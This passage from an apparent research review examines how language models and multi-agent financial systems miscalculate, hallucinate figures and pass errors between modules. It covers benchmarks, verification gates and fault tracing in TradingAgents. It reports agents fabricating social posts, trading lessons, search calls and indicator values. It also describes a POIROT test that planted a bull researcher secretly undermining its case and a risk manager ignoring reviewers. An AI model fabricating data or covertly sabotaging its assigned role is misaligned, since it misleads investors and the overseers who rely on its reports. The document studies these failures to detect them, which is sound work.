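Tong and colleagues also claim that producing a table uses up a model's capacity to reason, but their scores don't establish this. If each value in a table were as hard as a separate question and the errors were independent, Gemini would have got about 17% of tables right with formulas, far below its actual 70.70%. The researchers give a more direct example, in which a model calculates a measure correctly when asked for it alone and wrongly in a table, but the two questions concern different companies.

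Training a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 6,301 worked solutions generated by Gemini helped a little. When the model was not given formulas, its score rose from 47.92% to 56.46% on single values and from 15.29% to 19.11% on tables. The gain on tables is six more correct tables out of 157, and is not much larger than the gap between two scores reported for the untrained model, 15.29% and 12.50%. Giving the untrained model the formulas helped more, raising its scores by about 14 points on both kinds of question.

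### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

A final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, therefore generated 2,900 problems from templates, each with a program that calculates every intermediate result. The problems cover 58 topics, such as compound interest, and supply all the inputs, so a wrong answer can't come from misreading a filing. Their main score compares the model's steps with the program's:

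ChainEval = 0.9 × step agreement + 0.1 × final-answer score

A step scores zero unless its result is within 5% of the reference result. Within that range, it scores higher the closer its wording is to the reference step. The comparison matches steps in order but allows extra or missing ones.

GPT-5 got 82.0% of final answers right and had a ChainEval score of 66.6. A correct step loses points if it is worded differently, so this score does not mean that a third of the model's steps were wrong. Most of the leading models scored between 65 and 67, which suggests that wording limits the score near the top. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.0% of final answers right, which is surprisingly low for a strong reasoning model of its time. Xie and colleagues note that their scoring is sensitive to how a model formats its steps, so it may have missed some of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers.

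The 5% allowance also lets some wrong methods through. For example, adding two yearly returns of 10% instead of compounding them gives 20% rather than 21%, which would pass because the error is less than 5% of the true value.

To check the score, financial experts rated the reasoning and the final result of 100 answers separately. The two ratings almost always agreed, with a correlation above 0.94. Right answers therefore seldom came from bad reasoning on these short problems, which supplied all the inputs. The problems average between two and four steps, so this may not hold for longer work.

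### What running code fixes

A model that writes a program doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. If it needs 7.2 ÷ 0.181, the program returns 39.78, which avoids the rounding error in the Mohawk Commons answer. But the program would also take 90% of $62.1 million or apply the wrong formula for portfolio variance without flagging the mistake.

A tool built for one task can do more than a calculator because its developer has already chosen the formula. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, measured the effect of such tools by giving eight models investment tasks with written procedures, ready-made programs, both or neither. The written procedures alone raised the average score by 5.6 points out of 100, and the programs alone by 19.5. Both together raised it by 16.2 points, from 36.6 to 52.8. When the models had to write their own procedures first, they gained only 0.5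 points.

The benefit depended on the task. With both resources, scores rose by 27.8 points on building portfolios, where a program can search for the best weights, but by only 5.4 points on analyzing company accounts and not at all on collecting standard items from filings. That last result matters for ratios, because a program that calculates a ratio is little help if the model gives it the wrong items.

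A good program can still give wrong results if its inputs are inexact. In early trials, Bek and colleagues found that models corrupted the last few digits when copying a table of 900 numbers into a program, which changed which portfolio came out best. They solved this by having the program read the data directly.

*BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can run code and still fail. It tested nine combinations of model and agent software on 408 research tasks using a Chinese financial database. The agents could write and run database queries and Python programs, and correct them after an error. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, got 36.8% of the tasks right, and the worst got 16.2%. All nine combinations failed the same 169 tasks.

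The agents' code usually ran. In a sample of about 200 submissions, auditors found general syntax or runtime errors in two, and wrong financial formulas or other numerical errors in 83. A second reviewer, who had not seen those labels, found formula or other numerical errors in 63. These counts include conversion and rounding errors, so not all of them were errors of method.

Models had even more trouble with dates. Many tasks depend on what an investor could have known on a past date, such as testing whether a strategy would have worked. An annual report for the year to December may not come out until March, so a decision made in December cannot use it. A list of companies that trade today leaves out those that have since been delisted, which can make an old strategy look better than it was.

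In one task, an agent had to find the funds that a manager was known to run on December 24, 2025. It retrieved a record of an appointment that took effect on December 23 but became public only on December 25. The agent wrongly included the fund, even though it had both dates.

Comparing answers with a reference misses many of these errors. Of 380 audited runs that gave the right result, 193 broke a rule about dates or historical records, but the error did not affect the result on the data in use. When Bo and colleagues altered the data, for instance by delaying a disclosure, 111 of the 193 gave results that differed from the reference. A firm should therefore test a program on more than one date before relying on it. The alterations targeted each program's weakness, so the result does not estimate how often such programs would fail in practice.

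Code is still easier to check and correct than prose. A reviewer can see whether the code subtracts the first-quarter figure from the half-year figure, and can run a corrected version on every company at once.

### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting can help with long calculations because the model doesn't have to produce the result all at once. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-4 and the Chinese GLM models, which newer models have since replaced. When the prompt only asked for steps, the models often gave a plausible answer that the steps did not fully support. Adding three solved examples improved accuracy by roughly 50% compared with using no examples. The examples and the steps were introduced at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

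With the same method, GPT-4 scored 16.58% and GLM-4 scored 21.78% on harder accounting questions. More than half of the errors came from misunderstood or missing accounting principles. Writing out the steps gives a model more room to calculate, but it doesn't supply missing rules.

Newer studies also found errors that remained after step-by-step reasoning. *FAITH* asked every model for its reasoning before the answer, and Tong and colleagues ran the general models in a mode that reasons before answering. Neither study tested the same models without step-by-step reasoning, so they do not show how much it helped.

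Putting the formula in the prompt is a better-supported remedy, since it raised Gemini's score on tables by 32 points, but a model can still misapply the formula. In one case, the prompt included an instruction to subtract financial expenses from the denominator of a ratio, and the model left this step out and answered 0.4 instead of 0.5. For a measure that a firm uses every day, it is safer to put the formula and the choice of periods into a tested program that the model calls.

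### Which errors count as hallucinations

Researchers disagree about whether a miscalculation is a hallucination. *FAITH* counts any restored figure that contradicts the report as a hallucination, even if the cause is bad arithmetic. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) also uses the word broadly, with separate types for numerical, temporal and reasoning errors. Xie and colleagues reserve the term for content that the input does not support, and list computational, conceptual, sign and unit errors separately. In a sample of 200 answers from GPT-5-mini, they found calculation and concept errors but no hallucinations. *FinTrust* (2025), a set of tests for trustworthiness in finance, likewise has separate tasks for hallucination and numerical calculation.

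A good argument for the broad use of "hallucination" is that a client who reads that revenue grew by 120% is just as misled whether the model invented the figure or compared the wrong periods. The argument for the narrow use is that a tired analyst could also compare the wrong periods, and nobody would say the analyst had hallucinated.

The 120% answer and a fourth-quarter figure for Deshi calculated from annual data alone are both logical hallucinations under the definition used here, because their conclusions do not follow from the premises. An arithmetic slip technically qualifies too, but recording it separately as an ordinary mistake is more useful, since a calculator will fix it. A return on assets based on year-end assets is neither a hallucination nor a mistake if it is labeled as such. A correct table in the wrong file format is a failure to follow instructions, not a hallucination.

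Error rates from these tests are therefore not hallucination rates. Gemini failed 61.78% of the tables without formulas, but that figure can include tables that differed only in convention or had a single wrong value.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that is given both the correct answer and the model's answer. It correctly classified whether an answer was a hallucination in 95.6% of cases, but identified the type in only 56.1%. Its labels include both "reasoning hallucination" and "reasoning errors", which a human reviewer would also struggle to tell apart. A firm that keeps an error log would do better to describe what went wrong in plain terms, such as "compared six months with three".

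## How an error passes through a system of several modules

The tests so far examined the errors of a single model or agent. In many financial systems, one model's output goes to another model, which treats it as source material. Each part of such a system is a module that does one job, and a pipeline is a series of modules in which each works on the output of the one before.

An error made early in a pipeline can reach the end in a form that no longer resembles the original. It can also disappear if a later module corrects the figure or leaves it out. Xia and colleagues list "hallucination cascades" among the open problems of trading systems, and a few studies from 2026 have begun to measure them.

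### The modules of TradingAgents

TradingAgents is an open-source system structured like a trading firm. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which one trading decision takes 11 calls to language models and more than 20 tool calls. The data come from outside feeds, and the project page (TauricResearch, *TradingAgents*) lists yfinance as the default source for share prices and Alpha Vantage for company accounts and news. TauricResearch, the group behind the software, describes the system as a research tool, not a source of investment advice.

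| Module | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals analyst | Company accounts, earnings reports, insider trades | Report |
| Sentiment analyst | Social media posts and sentiment scores | Report |
| News analyst | News, government announcements, economic data | Report |
| Technical analyst | Share prices and trading volumes | Report |
| Bull and bear researchers | The analysts' reports and each other's arguments | A case for investing and a case against |
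| Debate facilitator | The debate | The view that prevailed |
| Trader | The analysts' reports and the result of the debate | A decision to buy, sell or hold, with reasons |
| Three risk reviewers | The trader's decision and reasons | Proposed changes |
| Fund manager (now "portfolio manager") | The risk reviewers' discussion | The final decision |

Only the fundamentals analyst works directly from the company's accounts. If its report gives a profit margin of 12%, the bull researcher cannot tell whether the 12% came from the accounts or from the model's memory. The fund manager is even further from the accounts, since it reads a discussion of a decision based on the reports.

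The debate does not solve this, because the bull and the bear draw on the same four reports, so a false margin goes into both arguments. They may disagree about whether 12% is good, but neither has a reason to doubt the number. This is an inference from the system's design. Xiao and colleagues measured investment returns over three months of 2024 and did not trace errors.

TradingAgents describes a "telephone effect", in which details drop out or change during a long conversation between agents. To prevent this, the system stores structured reports in a shared record, where each module looks up what it needs. This should keep figures from changing as they pass between modules, but it preserves false figures as well as correct ones.

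### When a module's input is missing

TauricResearch's release notes describe several faults that arose where modules connect. The notes do not count how often each fault occurred, but they show how invented material got into a working system:

- Until a May 2026 release, TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.2.5*, the sentiment analyst could fabricate social media posts. It now receives real posts and news before it writes its report.
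- TauricResearch's *Changelog* (2026) records that agents with no stored history of past trades could make up lessons from them.
- Before TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, released in August, the first speaker in a debate could invent the opponent's argument, although the opponent had not yet spoken. The trader also did not receive the technical analyst's report, so its proposed entry prices had no firm basis in the price history.
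- The instructions for the news analyst described a free-text search, but the tool accepted only a ticker. According to TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.3.1*, the model responded by making up search calls.

Most of these faults arose, like the AMD figures in the NVIDIA answer, because the model had to write about something the software had failed to supply. A better model might detect the omission more often, but the developers fixed the faults by changing the software around the model.

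The next module is unlikely to detect an invented post, because in a sentiment report it looks the same as a real one. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of systems built from language models, where fabricated facts pass between modules without triggering an error signal and confident wording discourages later checks.

A plain marker for missing data helps users notice errors. When TradingAgents could not read the portfolio manager's final rating, it used to record "Hold", which is a valid trading decision. It now records "REVIEW", so the user can see that something went wrong.

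### How one false figure becomes an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate the problem with a report on Boeing. Their pipeline has four modules:

1. The researcher module extracts figures from a filing. It gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The analyst module compares this with the previous year and reports an 8.3% increase.
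3. The writer module turns the increase into a story about "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions.
4. The reviewer module, which has no source documents, approves the report as well-structured and soundly reasoned.

The illustration does not give the previous year's cost, but an increase of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion. On these numbers, the true cost of $63.1 billion was a fall of about 4%. The first figure was 12.8% too high, which was enough to reverse the direction of the change:

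reported growth = (1 + error) × (1 + true growth) − 1 = 1.128 × 0.96 − 1 ≈ 8.3%

The effect on profit could be worse. If revenue were $70 billion, for example, the false cost would turn a gross profit of $6.9 billion into a loss of $1.2 billion.

Only the researcher and the writer introduce errors. The researcher's figure is a factual hallucination. The analyst's calculation is valid, but its result is false because it uses that figure. The writer then gives a cause that nothing in its input supports. This step would be invalid even if costs had risen by 8.3%, because a rise in costs doesn't show what caused it. The reviewer finds no contradiction because the false cost, the growth rate and the explanation are consistent with one another.

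The writer's sentence still includes the $71.2 billion, so anyone with the accounts could catch the error at the end. If the writer had mentioned only the 8.3%, a checker would have needed the costs for both years.

### How detection changed along the pipeline

Singh and Pawar tested a pipeline with these four modules, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about SEC filings with answers written by experts. After the researcher module had finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output for each question, which made 346 planted errors in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing error, at 12.8%, is too small to have come from this procedure.)

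They then tried to find the errors in each module's output in two ways. GPT-4o, a larger model, acted as a judge and looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct answers. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o judge | Found by number checker | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
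| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst calculated growth rates and ratios from the extracted figures. The reviewer made little difference, probably because it mostly approved the writer's text.

Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final report. That estimate is probably too high, because the detection rates do not separate errors that nobody noticed from errors that were no longer in the report. If the writer leaves out a planted figure, neither method can find it in the report, but it also does no harm there. In a later run with another model and no checks, 39% of the planted errors were absent from the final report.

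Their description of the original claim as "structurally destroyed" is also too strong. At least one of the two methods found 70.5% of the errors at every stage, so most of them stayed detectable.

A stronger judge found more errors, at least at the first stage. Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, compared with 51.4% for Llama-3-70B. Both found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts. An altered profit margin can look absurd on its own, but a large company's costs could plausibly be $63 billion or $71 billion.

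Singh and Pawar do not report how often the judges flagged correct figures. These rates alone do not show how well the judges would work in practice, because a judge that flagged every figure would have found all 346 errors but been useless.

### Checks at every handoff

A verification gate is a check between two modules that tests the first module's output before the second uses it. Singh and Pawar's gates were programs that compared the numbers in that output with reference values and allowed a difference of up to 2%. When a number failed, the gate marked it and sent the next module an instruction to use a corrected number.

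Another test on the 140 questions used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in every module. One version of the pipeline had no checks, another had a single check after the last module, and a third had a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| | No checks | Final check only | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Hallucination-free reports | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
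| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The benefit of the gates is far too large to be chance. Of the 346 errors, 163 survived only in the pipeline without checks, and nine survived only in the one with gates. (The paper's appendix prints these two labels the wrong way round, as the totals show.)

The comparison with the final check is much weaker evidence. That check was designed to record errors after the last module had finished, when nothing could correct them, so it could not have reduced the number of surviving errors. The drop from 60.7% to 58.4% must therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment compares gates that could change the report with a final check that could not.

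A firm would normally send a faulty report back for correction. In the first experiment, the number checker still found 67.1% of the errors in the final output, against 91.9% at the start, which gives a rough idea of how well this might work. Checking early is better, but a final check that could trigger a correction would probably help much more than the 58.4% figure implies.

How much the gates reduce quality is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar report that the quality score fell from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93 with gates. But the final check did not alter the text, so its reports should have scored about the same as those from the pipeline without checks, yet they scored 0.28 points higher. The gated reports scored only 0.23 points below the unchecked ones, a gap that could easily be noise.

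In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the report was still incomplete because the next module dropped the false figure without including the correct one. The quality score measured internal consistency and did not check figures against the accounts, so a fluent report with a false cost figure could score higher than an accurate one with a figure missing. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next module's prompt.

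### Why the survival formula does not work

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. The first gate missed 24.6% of the errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. They multiply these rates:

predicted survival = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

Multiplying the gates' miss rates assumes that an error missed by one gate has the usual chance of being caught by the next. If that were true, the gates together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They actually caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% caught by the first gate alone.

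The first gate caught about 261 errors and missed 85. The other two gates together should have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only about five because the gates mostly missed the same errors.

The three gates probably missed the same errors because they used the same method and the same reference values. If one gate could not match "71200" in a table with "$71.2B" in a sentence, the next would have the same trouble. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between their predicted survival rate and the measured 16.2% to format changes and rounding. A second gate would probably catch more errors if it used a different method, such as recalculating the growth rate instead of looking for the cost figure again.

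Another problem with the miss rates is that each is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the planted errors remained when the writer had finished, so the third gate could have caught at most that share. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that each gate flagged only errors that were still present.

| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged, of all 346 | Flagged, of those still present |
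|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

The second gate caught almost as large a share of the errors that reached it as the first did. The third was less effective, but it did not let through nearly 90% of the remaining errors. A firm that can afford only one gate should still put it after the first module, because the correction then reaches every later calculation.

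The table also shows that flagging an error did not remove it immediately. The first gate flagged about three-quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's output. Most of the decrease in that share came when the writer produced its report.

The formula leaves out errors that disappear without being flagged. About 80 errors got past all three gates, but only 56 were in the final reports, so at least 24 disappeared this way. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, the share of errors still present fell from 96.8% after the researcher to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%. These figures suggest that fewer of the original errors would survive in a longer pipeline, although Singh and Pawar expect survival to rise. Each additional module could, however, add errors of its own.

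The experiment has several other limits:

- All the planted errors were wrong numbers, and most were large. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%, which a gate that allows a 2% difference would catch less often.
- The modules ran on small models that developers have since surpassed. Newer models might question an odd figure more often, or carry a correction forward more reliably.
- The gates had the correct answers. A working system has only the filing, so its gate must first find the right row and period, and models often make errors at that step too.
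- The modules exchanged ordinary text. Singh and Pawar did not test a pipeline that passes each figure in a labeled field with a link to its source.

A survival rate of 16.2% is close to the best case for this kind of gate. Even a perfect number checker would have let through the writer's story about supply chains, because it contains no numbers.

### When later modules repair errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, with each model revising the answers of the ones before it. In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

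The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgment, so 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims were false. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
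| Correct claim damaged or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Models later in the system corrected false claims almost five times as often as they made them worse, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues explain that revision removes some useful detail along with the errors, so an answer can get a better hallucination score partly by claiming less.

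The averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. For example, the score for the last answer in the chains of three, 0.272413, is the same as Llama's overall average. The fall in the score may therefore reflect differences between the models as well as the benefit of revision.

In a separate test of six model orders, final scores ranged from 0.263 when Llama went last to 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did (lower is better). Even 0.338 is better than the 0.417 that GPT-5.3 scored alone, so revision probably helped, but the choice of the last model made a substantial difference.

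These results contradict Singh and Pawar's less than they seem to. In the Cascade study, every model received the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could answer the question again. In Singh and Pawar's system, the analyst received only the researcher's output, and the writer received only the analyst's.

The two studies also differed in subject matter. Most models can correct a statement that photosynthesis doesn't take place in chloroplasts, but few could reproduce a company's costs for one year accurately enough to correct $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion. Later modules therefore seem likely to repair well-known facts more often than obscure company figures, although neither study tested both.

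Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline also reached the right value for 26.6% of the planted errors, but they do not explain how. The researcher's notes may have given some figures twice, so that the program altered only one copy and a later module used the other.

### Tracing a fault back to its source

Once a firm discovers that a report is wrong, it has to find the module responsible. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested this on a twelve-agent version of TradingAgents. They planted one fault in each session:

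- The technical analyst presented a clear upward trend as a downward one.
- The fundamentals analyst made up revenues, margins and earnings.
- The news analyst invented a corporate scandal.
- The bull researcher pretended to argue for the investment while undermining it.
- The cautious risk reviewer argued for taking the maximum risk.
- The risk manager, who had the final say, ignored the reviewers' agreement to reduce risk.

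The researchers then compared two ways of finding the faulty component. In the first, a single model read the whole session and named the component. In the second, called POIROT, each of the twelve agents wrote a report on its own behavior and that of the others, then voted privately. In the full version of POIROT, the agents could also read each other's reports and ask questions before voting.

The table shows how often each method identified the correct one of 15 components, in 102 sessions per model. The middle two columns are calculated from the differences that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report.

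| Model | Single evaluator | Independent votes | Votes after sharing reports | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |

The agents did best when they voted without seeing each other's reports. Sharing the reports cut accuracy by 49 points for two of the models, and questions recovered only part of that loss. Questions did not help the third model.

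The cause was a fault that nobody had planted in the data feed, which was supplying company results from after the date of the simulated session. Most agents mentioned this in their reports. After reading that the other agents all suspected the fundamentals analyst, many agents added it to their own votes, and it then received as many votes as the component actually at fault. The single evaluator made a similar mistake. With GPT-OSS 120B, it blamed the fundamentals analyst in 68 of the 85 sessions where another component was at fault.

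Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call the anomaly harmless, and it was irrelevant to the fault they had planted. It would be a problem in a test of a trading strategy, because an investor could not have known those results at the time. In July, TauricResearch fixed a bug that let company reports dated after the test date into historical runs, although it may not have been the one behind this anomaly.

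In another unplanned problem during the sessions, two analysts reported values for market indicators without calling the tools that retrieve them. Those values had no visible source, so they were probably factual hallucinations. The later modules received them along with the genuine figures.

The independent votes worked because the agents had different roles and saw different parts of the session, so their mistakes were less alike. The three gates failed because their mistakes were too similar, and the agents' mistakes also became similar once they had read the same reports.

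POIROT can identify the faulty module only when a session is already known to contain a fault. Every session in the study contained exactly one planted fault, and the method always named one module. The study does not show how often the method would name a module in a session without faults, or how often the planted faults changed the final trading decision.

### How factual and logical errors travel

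None of these studies compares how factual and logical errors spread through a financial pipeline. Singh and Pawar inserted only false numbers. The claims below about logical errors are mostly inferred from how the modules work.

A factual hallucination can spread through sound reasoning, as the Boeing cost figure did, so a more careful analyst module will not help. The best place to catch such an error is the first handoff between modules, where the figure still appears with the company name and year.

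A logical hallucination can begin in any module, including one after a gate. Suppose the researcher correctly extracts first-quarter and half-year revenue, and a gate checks both figures against the filing and passes them. The analyst then compares the two directly, as in the earlier example, and reports growth of 120% instead of 20%. Neither percentage appears in the filing, so a number checker at the next handoff can't identify the correct one unless someone has already calculated it.

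The writer module takes the 120% as fact. It might write that sales more than doubled and recommend the shares on that basis. The invalid step in one module has become a false premise in the next, so a report can contain a long chain of valid inferences that all depend on one bad calculation.

Vinay treats factual errors and logical contradictions as separate failures, and notes that finding a contradiction requires comparing statements made at different points. Such a comparison would catch an analyst module that gave growth as 20% in one paragraph and 120% in another, but not one that used the wrong period consistently.

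The planted faults in TradingAgents provide only limited evidence on whether logical errors are harder to trace than factual ones. The technical analyst's reversed trend is the closest to a logical hallucination, because the prices were real but the conclusion was wrong. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that POIROT located this fault and the invented scandal more reliably than the others. The bull researcher's disguised pessimism was the hardest to locate, with three correct identifications in 51 sessions of the full version. In that case the researcher failed to do its assigned job, which is neither a false fact nor necessarily an invalid inference.

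A gate for logical errors has to repeat the calculation, so the analyst module would have to pass on the two revenue figures, the period each one covers and the formula used, along with the result. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) argues similarly that in financial research generally, data must keep their conventions, timing and origin from one step to the next, and that the software around the agent has to ensure this.

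Some systems already pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. Since April, the trader and two other decision-making modules in TradingAgents have had to return their answers in this form. The software can then reject a missing rating or one that isn't on the list of allowed ratings, but a field for quarterly growth will accept either 20% or 120%. A gate could reject the 120% if separate fields showed that one revenue figure covered three months and the other covered six.

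## How errors and omissions reach reports and investment decisions

A research report contains dozens of factual claims, so even a model that gets nearly every claim right can produce many reports that people shouldn't use without checking. A model can also mislead readers by leaving something out. The errors described below came from the models themselves, whereas researchers planted most of the errors in the pipeline studies.

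### How rare errors add up

Suppose that each claim in a report has the same probability p of being wrong, and that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. All n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.2% of claims are wrong, a report with 10 claims has an 11% chance of containing an error. The chance rises to 45% with 50 claims and 70% with 100. Keeping 95% of 50-claim reports free of errors would require an error rate of about 0.1% per claim.

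In November, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured both rates on the same reports. They had four agents each write a memo on each of 30 large companies for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, 1,440 memos in all. Each memo was to have about 1,000 words and a table of figures. The prompt limited the agents to the company's official documents for that quarter, such as its 10-Q and earnings release.

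A program then divided the memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if evidence about the same company, period and measure directly contradicted it. Luo and colleagues call a memo contaminated if it has at least one refuted claim. The "expected" column below shows the formula's result for each agent's average number of claims and error rate.

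| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos contaminated, expected | Memos contaminated, actual | Refuted claims per contaminated memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

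Fewer than 2% of each agent's claims were wrong, but roughly four memos in ten contained a wrong claim.

The formula predicts more contaminated memos than there were, which means errors clustered in some memos. The gap is small for DeepSeek and very large for Codex. If Codex's errors had been independent, its contaminated memos would have contained about 1.7 refuted claims on average instead of 3.02. Twenty-five Codex memos had six or more refuted claims, while no other agent had more than one such memo. Because of this clustering, Codex had both the highest error rate per claim and the most memos with no refuted claims.

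Much of this is because Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. Qwen made this mistake twice, and the other two agents never did. Without these statements, Codex's error rate would be 1.19%, the same as Qwen's. But they don't explain all the clustering, because independent errors at that lower rate would still have contaminated about 53% of Codex's memos.

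Repetition probably explains some of the rest. A memo gives its main figures in the summary, the table and the conclusion, so one mistake can count several times. In Codex's memo on Home Depot's final quarter of fiscal 2024, the program refuted seven of 47 claims, but these came from four distinct mistakes. Three sections gave comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release reported it as 0.8%.

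### What the wrong claims looked like

Of the 1,063 refuted claims, 774 gave a wrong value, 155 gave a wrong growth rate, and 134 wrongly denied that the company had disclosed something. Most are factual hallucinations. Some of the wrong growth rates are presumably logical hallucinations, but Luo and colleagues do not separate these from rates that the agent miscopied.

An investment practitioner also compared memos by three of the agents (all but Qwen) with the source documents, and found four recurring patterns:

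- **Time:** The memo describes something outside the reporting period, such as a later event presented as established fact.
- **Unit:** The documents contain the figure, but the memo gives it the wrong size or sign.
- **Context:** The agent uses the right document but the wrong place in it, such as the neighboring row of a table of forecasts.
- **Concept:** The memo treats two measures as one, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow, which also subtracts capital spending.

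A wrong sign is a small error that can do a lot of damage. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Kimi K3 that analyzed Pop Mart, a Chinese toy company. The agent reported that the shares were up 16.6% for the year, but the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

Time errors are especially hard for a program to catch. A company's documents for one quarter can't contradict a claim about something that happened later, so the program tends to mark the claim "unverified". Luo and colleagues do not count unverified claims as errors.

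### What the contamination rate leaves out

The contamination rate does not measure how serious an error is. A memo with a slightly wrong figure for sales per square foot counts the same as one that reports a profit as a loss.

The contamination rate also depends on the program's labels. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, or 94%. False alarms can't explain the main result, because even if 6% of all "refuted" labels were wrong, the overall contamination rate would fall from 39.7% to about 35% at the lowest. It would fall that far only if every wrong label were the only "refuted" label in its memo.

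Missed errors are harder to estimate. Luo and colleagues also audited the claims that the program had marked as verified, but the preprint has placeholders where the results should be. The Home Depot memo, which they print in full, suggests that the program missed some errors. Under "Latest Quarter Performance", the memo gives net sales of $39.7 billion and sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. The three product lines add up to nearly four times the company's net sales for the quarter, so their figures are evidently for the full year, yet the program marked all three claims as partially verified.

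The same paragraph reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, but then concludes that "no listed driver declined year over year". The program checked each claim separately and marked this conclusion as partially verified too.

The program correctly refuted the statement that comparable sales growth was not disclosed, but its basis was weak, because its record lists the metric it found as net sales, a different metric. The same method could also lead it to refute a true statement that a figure is missing.

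Automated grading is also unreliable for whole reports. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the same work independently, and referred 236 of 484 pairs of grades (48.8%) for further examination. Many of those grades may have been right, but a firm could not have relied on them without expert review.

### Newer models and human analysts

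*AgenticFinBench* tested newer models and found the same gap between the hallucination rates per claim and per report. It gave 230 real user requests to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Depending on the combination, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of affected answers, 0.9%, or about two of the 230. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on software called Pi, had 41.7%. It would have ranked first for meeting the task's requirements, but it came fourth after the researchers deducted points for false claims.

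Comparing 0.9% with the 37% for Codex's memos would greatly exaggerate the progress since GPT-5.5. *AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as hallucinated only if outside evidence contradicts it and nothing the agent retrieved supports it, so an error copied from a faulty source does not count. Under that rule, the answer that presented AMD's sample figures as NVIDIA's would contain no hallucinated revenue figure, because the figures were in the model's prompt.

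The average share of affected answers rose with the difficulty of the request, from 12.2% for simple retrieval to 19.6% for the most complex research. Longer answers with more claims may account for part of the increase.

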